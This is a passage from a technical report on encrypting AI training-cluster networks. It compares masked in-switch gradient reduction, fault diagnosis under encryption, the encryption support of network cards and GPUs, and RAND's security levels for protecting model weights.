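The example works because whole numbers wrap around exactly. Gradients are normally floating-point numbers, which store a limited number of significant digits, about seven decimal digits in the 32-bit format, and a separate exponent for the scale. If a worker adds a mask of 5,500,000 to a gradient of 0.0012, the result rounds to 5,500,000, and subtracting the mask gives zero.

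Workers could convert their gradients to whole numbers using a shared scale, but a sum over 1,024 workers can be 1,024 times as large as a single value, which takes ten extra bits. With 16-bit numbers, that leaves six bits for each gradient, including its sign. Gradients vary widely in size, so many of the small ones would round to zero.

With 32-bit numbers there is enough room for the sum, but a worker that would otherwise send 16-bit gradients then sends twice as much data, which cancels the whole saving from in-network reduction. Unmasked reductions avoid this by taking narrow inputs and keeping a wider running total. Nvidia says some of its newer communication routines do this with 32-bit totals. Masked reductions can't use narrow inputs, because each mask has to cover the full range of the final sum before the value leaves the worker. Masked whole numbers therefore make most sense for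 jobs that already send 32-bit gradients.

HEAR also has a scheme for floating-point numbers, which multiplies them by a secret number instead of adding one. If two workers have 0.5 and 0.25 and the secret is 1.6, they send 0.8 and 0.4. The switch returns 1.2, and dividing by 1.6 gives 0.75. This only works if every worker uses the same secret number at a given position, so an eavesdropper who compares 0.8 with 0.4 can see that one gradient is twice the other, without knowing either. Chrapek and colleagues accept that the scheme doesn't hide relationships between workers, and claim a weaker kind of security for it than for the whole-number scheme.

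The floating-point scheme also needs different hardware, because its exponents have to wrap around and standard floating-point units don't allow that. An existing switch could do the addition only if its arithmetic were programmable. Each number also needs two more bits to keep nearly all its precision. The scheme has no direct way to represent infinity or "not a number", which training software often uses to detect overflow.

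### Detecting a false sum

Masking hides the values but does not protect them from changes. In the example, a switch could add 5 to its result and return 70 instead of 65. The workers would subtract 26, get 44, and have no reason to doubt it.

Chrapek and colleagues describe tags that a switch can add together with the data, so that workers can check the final sum. They estimate that these tags could increase the data by more than 200 per cent, which means a worker would send more than three times its original vector. They know of no version for floating-point numbers. A ring with ordinary authenticated encryption sends about twice the vector and detects tampering on every packet. An operator who needs to detect tampering by the switches would therefore do better to give up in-network reduction.

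The table compares the choices for a large group of workers whose gradient vector is M bytes. It assumes 4,096-byte payloads and 32 extra bytes for each encrypted packet.

| Method | Each worker sends | What a switch can read | Workers notice if a switch changes data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaintext, switch adds | M | Gradients and sums | No |
| Link encryption, switch adds | 1.01 M | Gradients and sums | No |
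| End-to-end encryption, ring | 2.0 M | Headers only | Yes |
| Masked whole numbers, switch adds | M, or 2 M if gradients were 16-bit | Headers and masked values | No |
| Masked whole numbers with tags | More than 3 M | Headers and masked values | Yes |

An operator could combine masking with link encryption. Link encryption would detect tampering on the cables, and the masks would hide the gradients from the switches. A compromised switch could then corrupt a sum but not read it. This may suit a laboratory mainly worried about theft.

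### How fast HEAR runs

General-purpose homomorphic encryption, which allows calculation on encrypted data, needs far too much computation and bandwidth for adding gradients in switches. Chrapek and colleagues note that older schemes at least double the size of the data, and that some of the most flexible ones can take minutes to add 16-bit numbers. HEAR is fast because it supports only a few simple operations.

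They tested it on Piz Daint, a Swiss supercomputer with a 100-gigabit network. For large sums of integers, all-reduce throughput peaked at 9.5 gigabytes per second, compared with 11.1 without encryption. Throughput stayed at roughly 80 per cent of the unencrypted rate as the test grew to 1,152 processes on 32 servers. If a reducing switch ran at 80 per cent of its normal rate with masking, the all-reduce would take 1.25 times as long as in plaintext, still much less than the factor of two for a ring.

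They also simulated the effect on training, using 32-bit floating-point gradients and therefore the weaker scheme. Each training step took 31 per cent longer for ResNet-152, an image model that communicated only through all-reduces, and 3 to 17.5 per cent longer for GPT-3 and two other models. For some models, turning SHARP off would slow training by as much.

These results show that masking can run quickly on server processors, but not that it works in a SHARP cluster. Gradients start out in GPU memory, so either the GPU or the network card would have to apply the masks. In the earlier experiments, running AES-GCM on GPUs slowed training severely, although masks need only the part of the cipher that runs well in parallel. No operator appears to have announced masked all-reduces in a production training cluster.

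### Where the conflict matters

An operator whose switches only forward packets doesn't lose in-switch gradient addition by encrypting end to end. This probably includes many RoCE clusters, including any that use Meta's new MetaRoCE protocol. That could change, since researchers are working on in-network collectives for Ethernet, the subject of *EPIC* (2026).

Pipeline and expert traffic do not need a switch to add gradients. Plain data parallelism and tensor parallelism depend on all-reduces, so they would be slowed the most if encryption prevented switches from doing the addition.

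Fully sharded training replaces the all-reduce with a reduce-scatter, which gives each worker one slice of the summed gradients, and an all-gather, which gives every worker all the slices of the weights. Nvidia's *NCCL Release 2.27.3* added support for both operations on NVLink and InfiniBand SHARP together. A reducing switch greatly cuts what a worker receives in a reduce-scatter and what it sends in an all-gather, but the worker still sends about M bytes in the first and receives about M in the second. Each operation on its own therefore takes about as long as it would without the switch. The large saving comes only when the two run at the same time, because one loads the outgoing direction of the link and the other the incoming direction.

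The all-gather could also work with end-to-end encryption, because the switch only has to copy packets, not read them. All the receivers would need the same key, as they have in an Ultra Ethernet secure domain. If each pair of accelerators had its own key, only one receiver could decrypt the copies. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security analysis of Nvidia's confidential computing, says that protecting transfers among several GPUs requires a key for each pair. This may be why the Blackwell mode blocks multicast as well as addition.

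Adding gradients in the switch may become less important if more jobs send them in very short number formats to save bandwidth. In these formats, each block of numbers has its own scale factor, which a switch must take into account to add two blocks correctly. According to *A Switch-Centric In-Network Architecture for Accelerating LLM Inference in Shared-Memory Network*, even the NVLink switches of Nvidia's Rubin generation cannot do this. A job that sends its gradients this way already adds them on its accelerators.

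The incompatibility therefore matters for clusters that have SHARP turned on, run jobs dominated by all-reduces, and need to keep gradients secret from the switches. On InfiniBand, an operator can measure the slowdown from losing SHARP before buying encryption equipment by running a job with SHARP on and then off. If the switches support link encryption, an operator worried only about tapped cables can use it and keep SHARP.

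## Operating experience with faults on encrypted networks

Although a switch that adds gradients has to read the payload, an engineer looking for a fault rarely needs to, because most network faults show up in headers, timing and error counts. The fault-finding argument against encryption is therefore strongest where encryption hides headers that switches or monitoring tools use, and where the encryption system itself fails.

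### What engineers check when a job stalls

When one transfer in a collective operation fails, every accelerator in the group waits, so the stall looks much the same from every machine. Switches and network cards count the packets that each port sends, drops or finds damaged, but these counters are often too coarse to locate the fault. *An Efficient, Reliable and Observable Collective Communication Library* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes clusters of up to 24,000 GPUs where monitoring systems worked on a scale of seconds, while most collective operations finished in milliseconds or less.

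Congestion marks give more detail about crowded paths. A busy switch sets a mark in a packet's IP header, and the receiver reports it back to the sender. Packet captures, which copy the traffic at one port, show which packets arrived late or were resent. A full capture of a 400-gigabit link produces 50 gigabytes a second, so captures suit short investigations of a port that engineers already suspect.

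Engineers use connection identifiers to match a packet to a job. Each RDMA connection has a "queue pair" at either end, and every packet carries the number of the receiving queue pair. Traces from NCCL or another communication library record which collective operations each accelerator had started and which it had finished.

Sometimes these records don't identify the faulty part. *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* (2025) describes engineers running communication tests across the cluster to find a bad network card, and calls this tedious on large clusters.

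### How often the network fails

Link failures are expected to be frequent on very large clusters. *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have its first link failure in under half an hour, even if each link between a network card and a switch lasted five years on average (five years divided by 100,000 is 26 minutes). *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites a similar interval of about 30 minutes, based on GPU failure rates. Both figures are projections and were not measured on a real cluster.

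Operating records suggest links are a leading cause of trouble. In one cluster that Zhang and colleagues tracked for ten months of 2025, link failures outnumbered GPU failures and all other kinds. Many were "flaps", in which a link drops out and returns, and about half of those recovered within seconds.

In older records, the network accounts for a smaller share of failures. Meta's 2024 training run for Llama 3 had 419 interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 GPUs, or about one every three hours. According to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), faults in the GPUs and their memory caused nearly half of them. *SHIFT* (2025) cites earlier figures from Alibaba and Microsoft's Azure, which attributed to the network 15.8 per cent of Alibaba's training failures and 8.3 per cent of failures in Azure's InfiniBand clusters.

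However, a fault does not have to interrupt training. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo, Chow and colleagues, 2026) describes MRC, an extension of RoCE that OpenAI and Microsoft use in their largest training clusters. MRC spreads each connection over many paths and stops using paths that lose packets. Links between switches flapped constantly during very large training runs, with almost no effect on performance, and the operators gave repairs low priority.

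Faults next to a machine did more damage. In a job on 50,000 GPUs, a faulty transceiver cut throughput by about a quarter for a minute, the equivalent of losing about 200 GPU-hours. If the job had stopped completely while engineers searched for the cause, it would have lost about 8,300 GPU-hours every ten minutes. Slow diagnosis can therefore waste a lot of GPU time, but a network that routes around its own faults needs urgent diagnosis less often.

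Partial failures can last longer. *MCCL* cites evidence that slowdowns caused by congestion last 72 minutes on average. The job keeps running, so engineers may need detailed measurements to notice the problem.

### What each method leaves visible

The table describes the case where the operator encrypts everything the method normally covers. A passive tap copies the signal on a cable, and operators sometimes install their own for monitoring.

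| Method | Switch on the path | Passive tap | End host |
|---|---|---|---|
| No encryption | Everything | Everything | Everything |
| MACsec on every link | Everything, after decryption | Ethernet addresses, MACsec header, sizes and timing | Everything |
| IPsec | IP header with congestion marks, IPsec header, sizes and timing | Same as the switch | Everything, after the card decrypts |
| PSP | As for IPsec but with a PSP header, plus an outer UDP header and any inner headers left readable | Same as the switch | Everything, after the card decrypts |
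| Ultra Ethernet security sublayer | IP and UDP headers, security header, any transport headers left readable, sizes and timing | Same as the switch | Everything, after the card decrypts |
| Payload encrypted in the accelerator, then sent over RoCE | All network and RDMA headers, sizes and timing | Same as the switch | Headers and ciphertext; only the accelerator has the plaintext |

The argument that encryption makes faults harder to find hardly applies to link encryption such as MACsec. Engineers lose only the ability to read packets from a tap, and they can copy packets from a switch port instead.

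Encrypting the payload in the accelerator also leaves the headers readable, because the network card adds them afterwards. An operator can therefore hide the gradients and weights while engineers still see the connection numbers, packet numbers and memory addresses they use to diagnose faults, though this arrangement may reduce performance.

### Load balancing and congestion

Ethernet switches usually choose between equally good paths by hashing a packet's addresses and port numbers into a number that selects the path, so packets with the same values take the same path. In tests on 64 GPUs, Araujo and colleagues found that RoCE with one connection per transfer generally reached only half the possible throughput in large all-reduces, because several transfers collided on the same paths. Using 16 connections helped because the switches could spread them across different paths.

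Ordinary IPsec can undo that improvement. It encrypts the port numbers, so a switch that hashes only addresses and ports would send all the connections between two cards along one path. Operators can avoid this by adding an outer UDP header with varying port numbers, or by using separate IPsec connections if their switches can hash the IPsec identifier. An IETF draft (2026) for a successor to the IPsec packet format includes a readable identifier for the inner flow, which switches could use to choose paths.

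PSP has an outer UDP header, and the sender can vary its source port to spread traffic. PSP's Crypt Offset setting controls how far into the inner packet encryption begins. Google Cloud gives the example of leaving part of a TCP header readable but still authenticated. If a network card carried RoCE inside PSP, an offset of 20 bytes would expose the inner UDP header and the basic RDMA header, which contains the connection and packet numbers. The memory addresses and data come later and would stay encrypted.

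Ultra Ethernet puts a path-selection number in the UDP source port, ahead of the encrypted part of the packet, so switches can still spread encrypted traffic across paths. Hoefler and colleagues describe choosing which transport headers to encrypt as a trade-off between preventing information leaks and keeping the network visible to the operator. MRC can avoid hashing by writing the complete route into the outer IP address, and encryption that left this address readable would not interfere with routing.

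Congestion marks also work under end-to-end encryption because they are in the IP header. Switches have no keys, so Ultra Ethernet leaves the marks unauthenticated, and someone who controls a switch could forge them to slow a job down. The added risk is small because that person could also drop packets. Encryption does make congestion harder to diagnose. Engineers can find out which port is congested and which machines are sending through it, but not which connection is responsible, unless the operator leaves its identifier readable.

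### Packet trimming

Packet trimming conflicts more directly with end-to-end encryption. When a switch has no room for a packet, it can cut off the payload and forward the headers at high priority. The receiver then detects the loss immediately and requests retransmission. But trimming also removes the authentication tag at the end of the packet, so the receiver can't verify what is left. An ordinary IPsec receiver would discard the trimmed packet, and the sender would have to detect the loss some other way.

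Ultra Ethernet receivers accept trimmed packets without authentication but restrict what those packets can do; for example, a trimmed packet must not open a new connection. The security header adds 12 or 16 bytes, so the operator must also set every switch to keep enough of the packet. With MACsec, trimmed packets can still be authenticated because the switch trims plaintext and then encrypts the shortened packet for the next link.

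Test equipment has had trouble with trimming even without encryption. At an interoperability event described in *Ultra Ethernet Consortium (UEC)*, by the German network-testing company EANTC, trimming was the only Ultra Ethernet feature that participants could demonstrate. The test tool generated Ultra Ethernet traffic but could not interact with the trimmed packets. EANTC notes that its time was limited and the test was not comprehensive.

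### Faults that encryption adds

A machine that misses a key change cannot exchange data with the others. Ultra Ethernet reduces this risk by letting receivers store several keys at once, so they can still read packets encrypted with the old key during the change. If a machine still lacks the new key when the others discard the old one, the job loses that machine as if its network card had failed.

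Ultra Ethernet also requires each encrypted connection to close and reopen after two billion packets, so that an attacker can't replay old ones. A single connection that filled a 400-gigabit port with 4,096-byte packets would reach this limit in under three minutes. Reopening normally adds at most one round trip of delay, but a bug in this step could cause a puzzling stall that recurs every few minutes.

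Mismatched settings are another risk, especially between suppliers. In July 2026 the Ultra Ethernet Consortium clarified how equipment should create the initialization-vector mask in one of its key modes. The sender and receiver both feed this value into the cipher, so two cards that calculated it differently would reject every packet from each other. An ambiguity in the specification could therefore stop all traffic between them, though the clarification doesn't prove that this happened.

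Operators have reported comparable faults unrelated to encryption. Zhang and colleagues traced one series of crashes to inconsistent limits on packet size. Their communication library appeared to be at fault because it crashed while NCCL worked, but the customer's newer version of NCCL contained a fix that their library lacked. Encryption lengthens packets, which gives operators another way to get these limits wrong. In another case, the operating system changed a network card's address identifier after a brief link failure, and the training job collapsed. A similar change could also invalidate encryption keys if an operator ties them to addresses.

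A failed integrity check can indicate damaged data, the wrong key or an attack, and in every case the sender may detect only a lost packet. A transport such as MRC would respond by trying other paths, which would not help if the key were wrong. If every path to one machine appears to fail at once, its keys are a likely cause. Ultra Ethernet has counters for security errors, which should help engineers tell these cases apart if their monitoring tools collect the counters.

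Encryption could also slow recovery from a link failure, because devices using MACsec may have to agree on keys again before the link can carry traffic. *NVIDIA Spectrum-X* (2026) indicates how sensitive training is to such delays. In the supplier's simulation of 256,000 nodes, collective operations took 53 per cent longer when a card needed 100 milliseconds to stop using a failed link, and 260 per cent longer when it needed 300 milliseconds. Waiting for keys on a restored link does less harm if the machine has other links, as it does under MRC, but a machine with only one link would remain cut off until the key exchange finished.

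Most of these encryption faults are inferred from the protocols, so they show what can go wrong but not how often it does. Fault records from AWS's encrypted back-end network would be much better evidence.

### Tracing at the hosts

Engineers can make up for much of the information they lose to encryption on the wire by measuring at the hosts. The communication library handles a transfer before the network card encrypts it and is notified of completion after the card at the other end has decrypted it, so encryption in the card does not hide the library's measurements.

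NCCL's own tracing tools follow individual collective operations. Zhang and colleagues found this insufficient, because several operations can share one network card and a trace of one does not reveal the state of the link. Their library, VCCL, records when each RDMA request starts and finishes and calculates throughput over a sliding window of requests, at microsecond resolution. It reports a network problem only if throughput falls by more than half and unsent data builds up on the card.

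The company behind VCCL tested this rule on four staged jobs: a normal one, one that was stopped deliberately, one with competing network traffic, and one with an overloaded GPU. VCCL reported a network fault only for the competing traffic. The test was small and not independent. The company also says that in one production cluster, engineers could diagnose nearly 100 per cent of problems while jobs were running after it added VCCL to its other diagnostic tools.

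VCCL can identify the port where traffic is slow, but not necessarily the switch or cable responsible, which active probes can find. In the clusters that Araujo and colleagues describe, the machines run software that collectively tests every link each millisecond by sending packets along a chosen route to a switch and back. If probes return from the nearest switch but not from the next layer, the fault is between the two layers. This method also detects switches that have stopped forwarding packets even though their links and control software appear healthy. It requires the routing information to be readable, but not the payload.

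Host software can also fail. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training jobs that hung when network cards failed, and a bug in NCCL 2.27 prevented the library from reporting those failures as errors. An operator who relied on the library alone could have missed the cause. Such failures are a good reason to keep independent probes and port counters, but since both work on encrypted networks, they are a weak reason to leave the data in plaintext.

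Captures are still useful when engineers need the exact order of packets at a particular switch. If the headers they need are encrypted, someone with the keys could decrypt the capture later, but storing keys and captured weights would create a new target for thieves. It is safer to try to reproduce the fault with random data and encryption turned off. If the fault disappears, encryption is a likely cause.

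## Product specifications and hardware limits

The last of the five reasons is that the hardware cannot encrypt traffic at the speed of the fabric. This could mean that nobody makes a device that can, that the devices in existing clusters can't, or that operators have the feature but leave it off. AWS encrypts its back-end network, so the first is not true in general. Whether the equipment other operators can buy is able to encrypt at fabric speed depends on whether the link is InfiniBand, Ethernet or scale-up.

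### Current products

Nvidia's ConnectX cards connect servers to either InfiniBand or Ethernet. Broadcom sells the Thor Ultra network card, announced in October 2025, and the Jericho 4 switch chip, which it designed mainly for links between data centres. AMD's Pollara 400 is an Ethernet card for AI clusters. In the table, "unclear" means that the supplier's product description is not enough to answer the question.

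| Product | Link and top speed | Encryption | Full speed while encrypting | Covers direct memory access | Keys or connections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia ConnectX-7, some models | InfiniBand or Ethernet, 400 Gb/s | Probably IPsec, MACsec and TLS | Unclear | Unclear for RoCE | Unclear |
| Nvidia ConnectX-8 | InfiniBand, 800 Gb/s; Ethernet, 2 × 400 Gb/s | IPsec, MACsec, PSP | Unclear | Unclear for RoCE | Unclear |
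| Nvidia ConnectX-9 | InfiniBand or Ethernet, 800 Gb/s | IPsec, TLS, PSP | Unclear | Unclear for RoCE | Unclear |
| Broadcom Thor Ultra | Ethernet, 800 Gb/s | PSP | Yes, according to Broadcom | Unclear | Unclear |
| AMD Pollara 400 | Ethernet, 400 Gb/s | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Google 1RMA | Google's own protocol, 100 Gb/s | Built into the card | Yes | Yes | No long-lived connections to store |
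| Nvidia Spectrum-6 switch | Ethernet, 800 Gb/s per port | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Broadcom Jericho 4 switch | Ethernet, 51.2 Tb/s in total | MACsec | Yes, according to Broadcom | Yes, because MACsec covers whole frames | Unclear |
| Nvidia Hopper GPU | NVLink, 900 GB/s | None in Protected PCIe mode | No | No | None |
| Nvidia Blackwell GPU | NVLink, 1,800 GB/s | In the GPU | Nearly | Yes | Unclear |
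| Nvidia Rubin GPU | NVLink, 3,600 GB/s | Across the rack | Unclear | Yes | Unclear |
| Google TPU | ICI | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

Suppliers often publish the port speed and the supported encryption protocols, but not how fast the port runs with encryption on or how many keys the card holds. The table therefore shows that encryption hardware is widely available, but for most products it doesn't show whether the hardware can protect a training fabric at full speed.

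### InfiniBand

The claim that no device can encrypt is closest to true for InfiniBand. Nvidia's cards have ciphers for IPsec, PSP, MACsec and TLS, but RDMA traffic on InfiniBand has its own packet format and uses none of these protocols. A card can therefore have both a cipher and an InfiniBand port and still be unable to encrypt that port's RDMA traffic.

Product labels may not show which types of network traffic a card can encrypt. Nvidia describes its ConnectX-9 C9180 card as "Crypto Enabled" and lists its speed as 800 gigabits per second on either InfiniBand or Ethernet, but the label does not establish that encryption works on both.

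An operator could run ordinary IP traffic over InfiniBand and encrypt that, but would lose the speed of RDMA. It could also encrypt the data in the accelerator before the network card receives it. Many of Nvidia's cards can switch to Ethernet, where their ciphers are more useful, but the operator would have to replace every InfiniBand switch and give up SHARP.

### Ethernet

Ethernet cards with encryption have been on sale for years. The BlueField-2 card that Diamond and colleagues tested in 2022 could carry RoCE inside IPsec. For newer, faster cards, Nvidia lists RoCE and encryption as separate features without saying whether they work together.

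The lists also vary between documents. Nvidia names IPsec and PSP as the encryption methods in its manual for the plug-in version of ConnectX-8. It adds MACsec in the manual for a version that fits servers built to an open industry design, and Nvidia (2025) names all three in a datasheet that appears to describe the same card. The omission of MACsec from the plug-in manual's encryption methods is probably an editing error, because the manual includes IEEE 802.1AE, the formal name of MACsec, in a list of supported standards.

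*ConnectX-9 SuperNIC*, Nvidia's datasheet for the next generation, lists IPsec, TLS and PSP but again omits MACsec. An operator that had built its key management around MACsec would need to check with Nvidia before upgrading.

MACsec should in principle cover RoCE, because it encrypts the whole Ethernet frame. Hasan and Inavolu's test system, described earlier, combines MACsec with RDMA. IPsec and PSP can also carry RoCE, but the card has to pass data from its RDMA engine to its cipher without involving the host's processor. Nvidia (2025) added an encryption feature to ConnectX-8 that spreads packets across processor cores while the card encrypts and decrypts them. This helps ordinary network traffic but is little use for RDMA, which bypasses those cores.

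Broadcom says its Thor Ultra card encrypts at line rate with PSP. No published test supports this claim, but if it is correct, a commercial card can already encrypt at 800 gigabits per second.

Google's A3 Ultra GPU machines use ConnectX-7 cards, so whether they can encrypt depends on which version of the card Google bought.

Suppliers give switches less attention. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* says the Spectrum-6 chip carries 102.4 terabits per second and attributes encryption to the BlueField-4 processor, which contains a ConnectX-9 card. If a switch has no cipher, operators cannot run MACsec on every link, but end-to-end encryption is still possible.

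Reprogramming a switch to do the encryption is not a practical substitute. Bångsbo and colleagues tried it, partly because network cards with built-in encryption are expensive and tie the buyer to one supplier, but it was far too slow in their tests. Since 2025, Intel has also been phasing out the Tofino switches they used.

### Products with the Ultra Ethernet security sublayer

The Ultra Ethernet security sublayer is designed for AI clusters, but few if any products clearly offer it. Semiconductor Engineering expects suppliers to put it in network cards with ports of 800 gigabits and 1.6 terabits per second, but names no card that has it. It expects some cards to support only Ultra Ethernet and others to run RoCE as well. Cards that run both would need IPsec in addition to the new sublayer, so they would need more encryption circuitry.

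Rambus already sells chipmakers circuit designs for the sublayer that it says run at line rate, according to Semiconductor Engineering. A chipmaker still has to build the design into a card, test it and write the firmware.

AMD markets the Pollara 400 as ready for Ultra Ethernet and has announced an 800-gigabit successor, Vulcano, for 2026. Ultra Ethernet's encryption sublayer is optional, so a product can support Ultra Ethernet without supporting its encryption. Buyers would have to ask specifically whether the sublayer is included.

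### Scale-up links

Encryption on NVLink depends mainly on the GPU's generation, with Blackwell as the dividing line. Nvidia said in a forum reply that Blackwell encrypts at or near line rate, which is roughly right. In Asad and Grunseid's tests, encryption reduced the bandwidth of direct copies between GPUs by 11 to 12 per cent when the GPUs' copy engines moved the data, and by about 18 per cent when their main processing units did.

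Google has not said whether it encrypts ICI. The 2025 specification for UALink, an AMD-backed open alternative to NVLink, includes encryption, but any particular accelerator may not implement it.

### Chip area and power

Encryption at these speeds requires dedicated circuits. Asad and Grunseid found that one core of a recent Intel server processor could encrypt at most about 13.9 gigabytes per second with AES-GCM. An 800-gigabit port carries 100 gigabytes per second in each direction, so it would need about seven cores to encrypt outgoing traffic and another seven to decrypt incoming traffic. A server with eight such ports would need about 115 cores just for encryption.

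A hardware cipher circuit can process one 16-byte block per clock cycle. At an assumed one billion cycles per second, it handles 128 gigabits per second, so an 800-gigabit network card needs seven copies of the circuit in each direction, or 14 in total. A Spectrum-6 switch chip would need 800 copies to decrypt all incoming traffic and another 800 to re-encrypt it. This helps explain why suppliers put ciphers in cards more often than in the switches at the centre of a cluster. The Jericho 4, a large switch chip, does include them, but its total speed is half that of the Spectrum-6.

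Semiconductor Engineering lists chip area and power among the requirements for encryption in AI networks, and says more than a decade of use has shown that MACsec and IPsec are affordable. It gives no figures for chip area or power.

Nvidia's specifications give a rough measure of how much power encryption uses. Nvidia sells the same 400-gigabit ConnectX-7 card with and without encryption, and lists typical power as 25.9 watts with it and 24.9 watts without. Other pairs of models also differ by 4 to 5 per cent. Nvidia doesn't say whether the cards were encrypting when it measured their power, so they may use more while encrypting.

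If the difference is one watt per card, 10,000 cards would use an extra 10 kilowatts. About 14 of the 10,000 GPUs would use the same amount, at the 728 watts a busy B200 drew in one of Asad and Grunseid's tests. Power is therefore a weak reason to leave encryption out of network cards. It matters more in a switch, where the heat is concentrated. One watt for every 400 gigabits per second would add 256 watts to a Spectrum-6 chip.

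### Room for keys

The number of keys a network card must store depends on how many other machines it talks to. IPsec uses a separate key record, called a security association, for each direction of traffic. If every card in a 10,000-card cluster talked to every other, each would need 19,998 records. If each card had 16 connections to every peer, and the operator gave each connection its own records to spread traffic over more paths, each card would need about 320,000.

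If each record takes 128 bytes for the key, counters and protection against replayed packets, those totals come to 2.6 and 41 megabytes. A card can store the overflow in the server's memory, but it then has to fetch a record before processing some packets, which adds delay.

Most training jobs need far fewer keys, because a card communicates only with the members of its own groups. It needs two records per peer, which comes to four in a ring, where it has two neighbours, and 126 in a group of 64 that exchanges expert traffic. Even when a card belongs to several groups at once, the total is usually in the hundreds. Key storage is a more serious limit for very large expert groups, and for clouds where one card serves many customers or connections.

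PSP and Ultra Ethernet ease the limit on how many keys a card can hold by deriving keys instead of storing them all. The public specifications rarely state this limit, so operators would have to ask the supplier or test for it.

### Clusters already installed

Many installed cards can't encrypt even though other versions of the same card can. Nvidia lists five plug-in ConnectX-7 models that run at 400 gigabits per second, and only one has encryption. Three of the five are still in production, and two of those three lack encryption.

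The model numbers of the paired cards differ by one letter. MCX75310AAC-NEAT supports encryption and MCX75310AAS-NEAT does not, so an operator could tell from purchase records which cards in its cluster can encrypt. The two versions have the same size, ports and speeds, so they may contain the same chip with the cipher disabled in one. Nvidia doesn't say whether a licence or new firmware could enable the cipher later.

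Replacing the cards would be expensive and disruptive, but possible. A cluster with one card per GPU would need thousands of new cards, and technicians would have to shut down each server to install them. The operator could replace the cards gradually, encrypting traffic first between the servers that had new ones. Encrypting NVLink traffic on Hopper would require replacing the GPUs themselves.

Whether a cluster can encrypt its traffic depends on its card model and network type as well as its age. A ConnectX-7 cluster may have usable ciphers if the buyer chose the right model, while a newer InfiniBand cluster may not. Age matters more for the Ultra Ethernet sublayer, because the consortium published its specification only in June 2025. Cards designed before then could add the sublayer only if their hardware is flexible enough.

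### Firmware and features left off

Nvidia warns that its descriptions of ConnectX-8 and ConnectX-9 cover what the hardware can do, and that availability depends on the firmware. For example, the general description of ConnectX-8 lists Ethernet speeds of up to 800 gigabits per second, but according to the firmware notes, a single port doesn't support that speed, and the alternative is two 400-gigabit ports.

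The firmware can also affect how well a card protects its keys. In its December 2025 notes for ConnectX-8, Nvidia describes a setting that lets all the card's cipher engines work in "wrapped" mode as well as plaintext mode. This appears to mean that software can give the card keys in encrypted form, which would make them harder to steal from the host.

Blackwell's NVLink encryption is the clearest example of a feature that operators can leave off. In Asad and Grunseid's system, it was part of confidential computing, which also required a protected virtual machine on a suitable Intel processor. Operators whose processors can't run one may be unable to use NVLink encryption even if their GPUs support it.

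Confidential computing also takes away tools engineers use to tune training. Nvidia's profiler stops tracing work on the GPU, and fine-grained timers become unreliable, because both could leak information about protected data. With GPUDirect RDMA blocked as well, a laboratory could reasonably decide the mode is unsuitable for a large training run. That decision would be based on speed and convenience, and would not show that the hardware cannot encrypt.

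### What suppliers' threat models exclude

A threat model is a supplier's statement of which attacks its product should withstand. Thiergart and colleagues say in their draft SL5 standard that the threat models for commercial AI accelerators exclude physical attacks. This is a serious gap for training fabrics, because tapping a cable is a physical attack.

Asad and Grunseid describe confidential computing more generously. They say it protects data from people who could otherwise read it, including those with physical access. However, they measured only its performance and assumed it was secure.

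The two accounts are partly compatible. Encrypted NVLink should stop someone with a simple cable tap from reading the data, but a supplier can still refuse to guarantee its product against someone who opens a server, attaches probes to its memory or takes a key from a chip. For example, in a 2020 white paper on SEV-SNP, which protects virtual machines, AMD excludes attacks on the memory connections of a running server. AMD also does not promise that a protected machine will stay available, so a malicious host can shut it down.

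Thiergart and colleagues point out that Blackwell's memory isolation and code checks rely on the processor's trusted environment and are not controlled by the GPU itself. An attacker who defeated the processor's protection might therefore reach data on the GPU without touching an NVLink cable. In Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, the accelerator does not have to trust the processor.

Thiergart and colleagues also warn of composition attacks, in which someone combines several permitted operations to extract data. They say current products have no mechanism to prevent such attacks. Encryption between GPUs would not help, because the GPUs would be running authorised code on data they had already decrypted.

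### Which limits new products should remove

Nvidia's 2026 generation removes some of the limits. ConnectX-9 supports IPsec, TLS and PSP on 800-gigabit ports, and Nvidia made the adapter's firmware generally available in February 2026 (Nvidia, 2026). In a June release, Nvidia told one group of customers to use a separate firmware package, so the public notes don't apply to every system (Nvidia, 2026).

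| Limit | Product that should remove it | Date |
|---|---|---|
| No encryption on 800-gigabit Ethernet cards | Thor Ultra; ConnectX-9 | Announced October 2025; firmware released February 2026 |
| Plaintext NVLink on Hopper | Blackwell; Vera Rubin | Blackwell tested by June 2026; Vera Rubin announced January 2026 |
| No Ultra Ethernet security sublayer | Future 800-gigabit and 1.6-terabit cards | No firm date |
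| No encryption of RDMA on InfiniBand | None announced for ConnectX-9 | None |
| No protection against physical attacks in commercial threat models | None announced | None |

The last two rows are unlikely to change quickly. Thiergart and colleagues say that security features in accelerators take years to develop, and that customers have to influence the design while the supplier is still planning the chip.

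## What security-level documents ask for

Whether a training fabric can acceptably be left unencrypted depends partly on whom the operator wants to keep out. Guards and locked doors may be enough against an amateur hacker but not against an intelligence service. RAND, a US research organisation, has published a scale that matches security measures to classes of attacker, and other groups have begun to turn its levels into standards. RAND's wording does not make clear whether the links inside a cluster need encryption. A draft standard for the highest level requires encryption between accelerators, but it is at an early stage, and it is not clear that current products can meet all its requirements.

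### RAND's five levels

RAND (2024) sorted attackers into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, according to their money, skills, staff and existing access. It then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop the class with the same number. Every class has all the abilities of the classes below it, and every level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples | What RAND adds for weights in transport and use |
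|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs | Hobbyists; experienced hackers making completely untargeted attacks | At least 128-bit encryption across untrusted networks, such as the internet |
| SL2 | OC2: professionals making a moderate effort | Individual professional hackers; capable groups pursuing low-priority targets | No plaintext weights on public or unencrypted channels |
| SL3 | OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Disgruntled employees; industrial spies; well-funded terrorist groups | Nothing new |
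| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | State-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies | Confidential computing, when available |
| SL5 | OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | The few operations that the most capable states put first | Nothing new |

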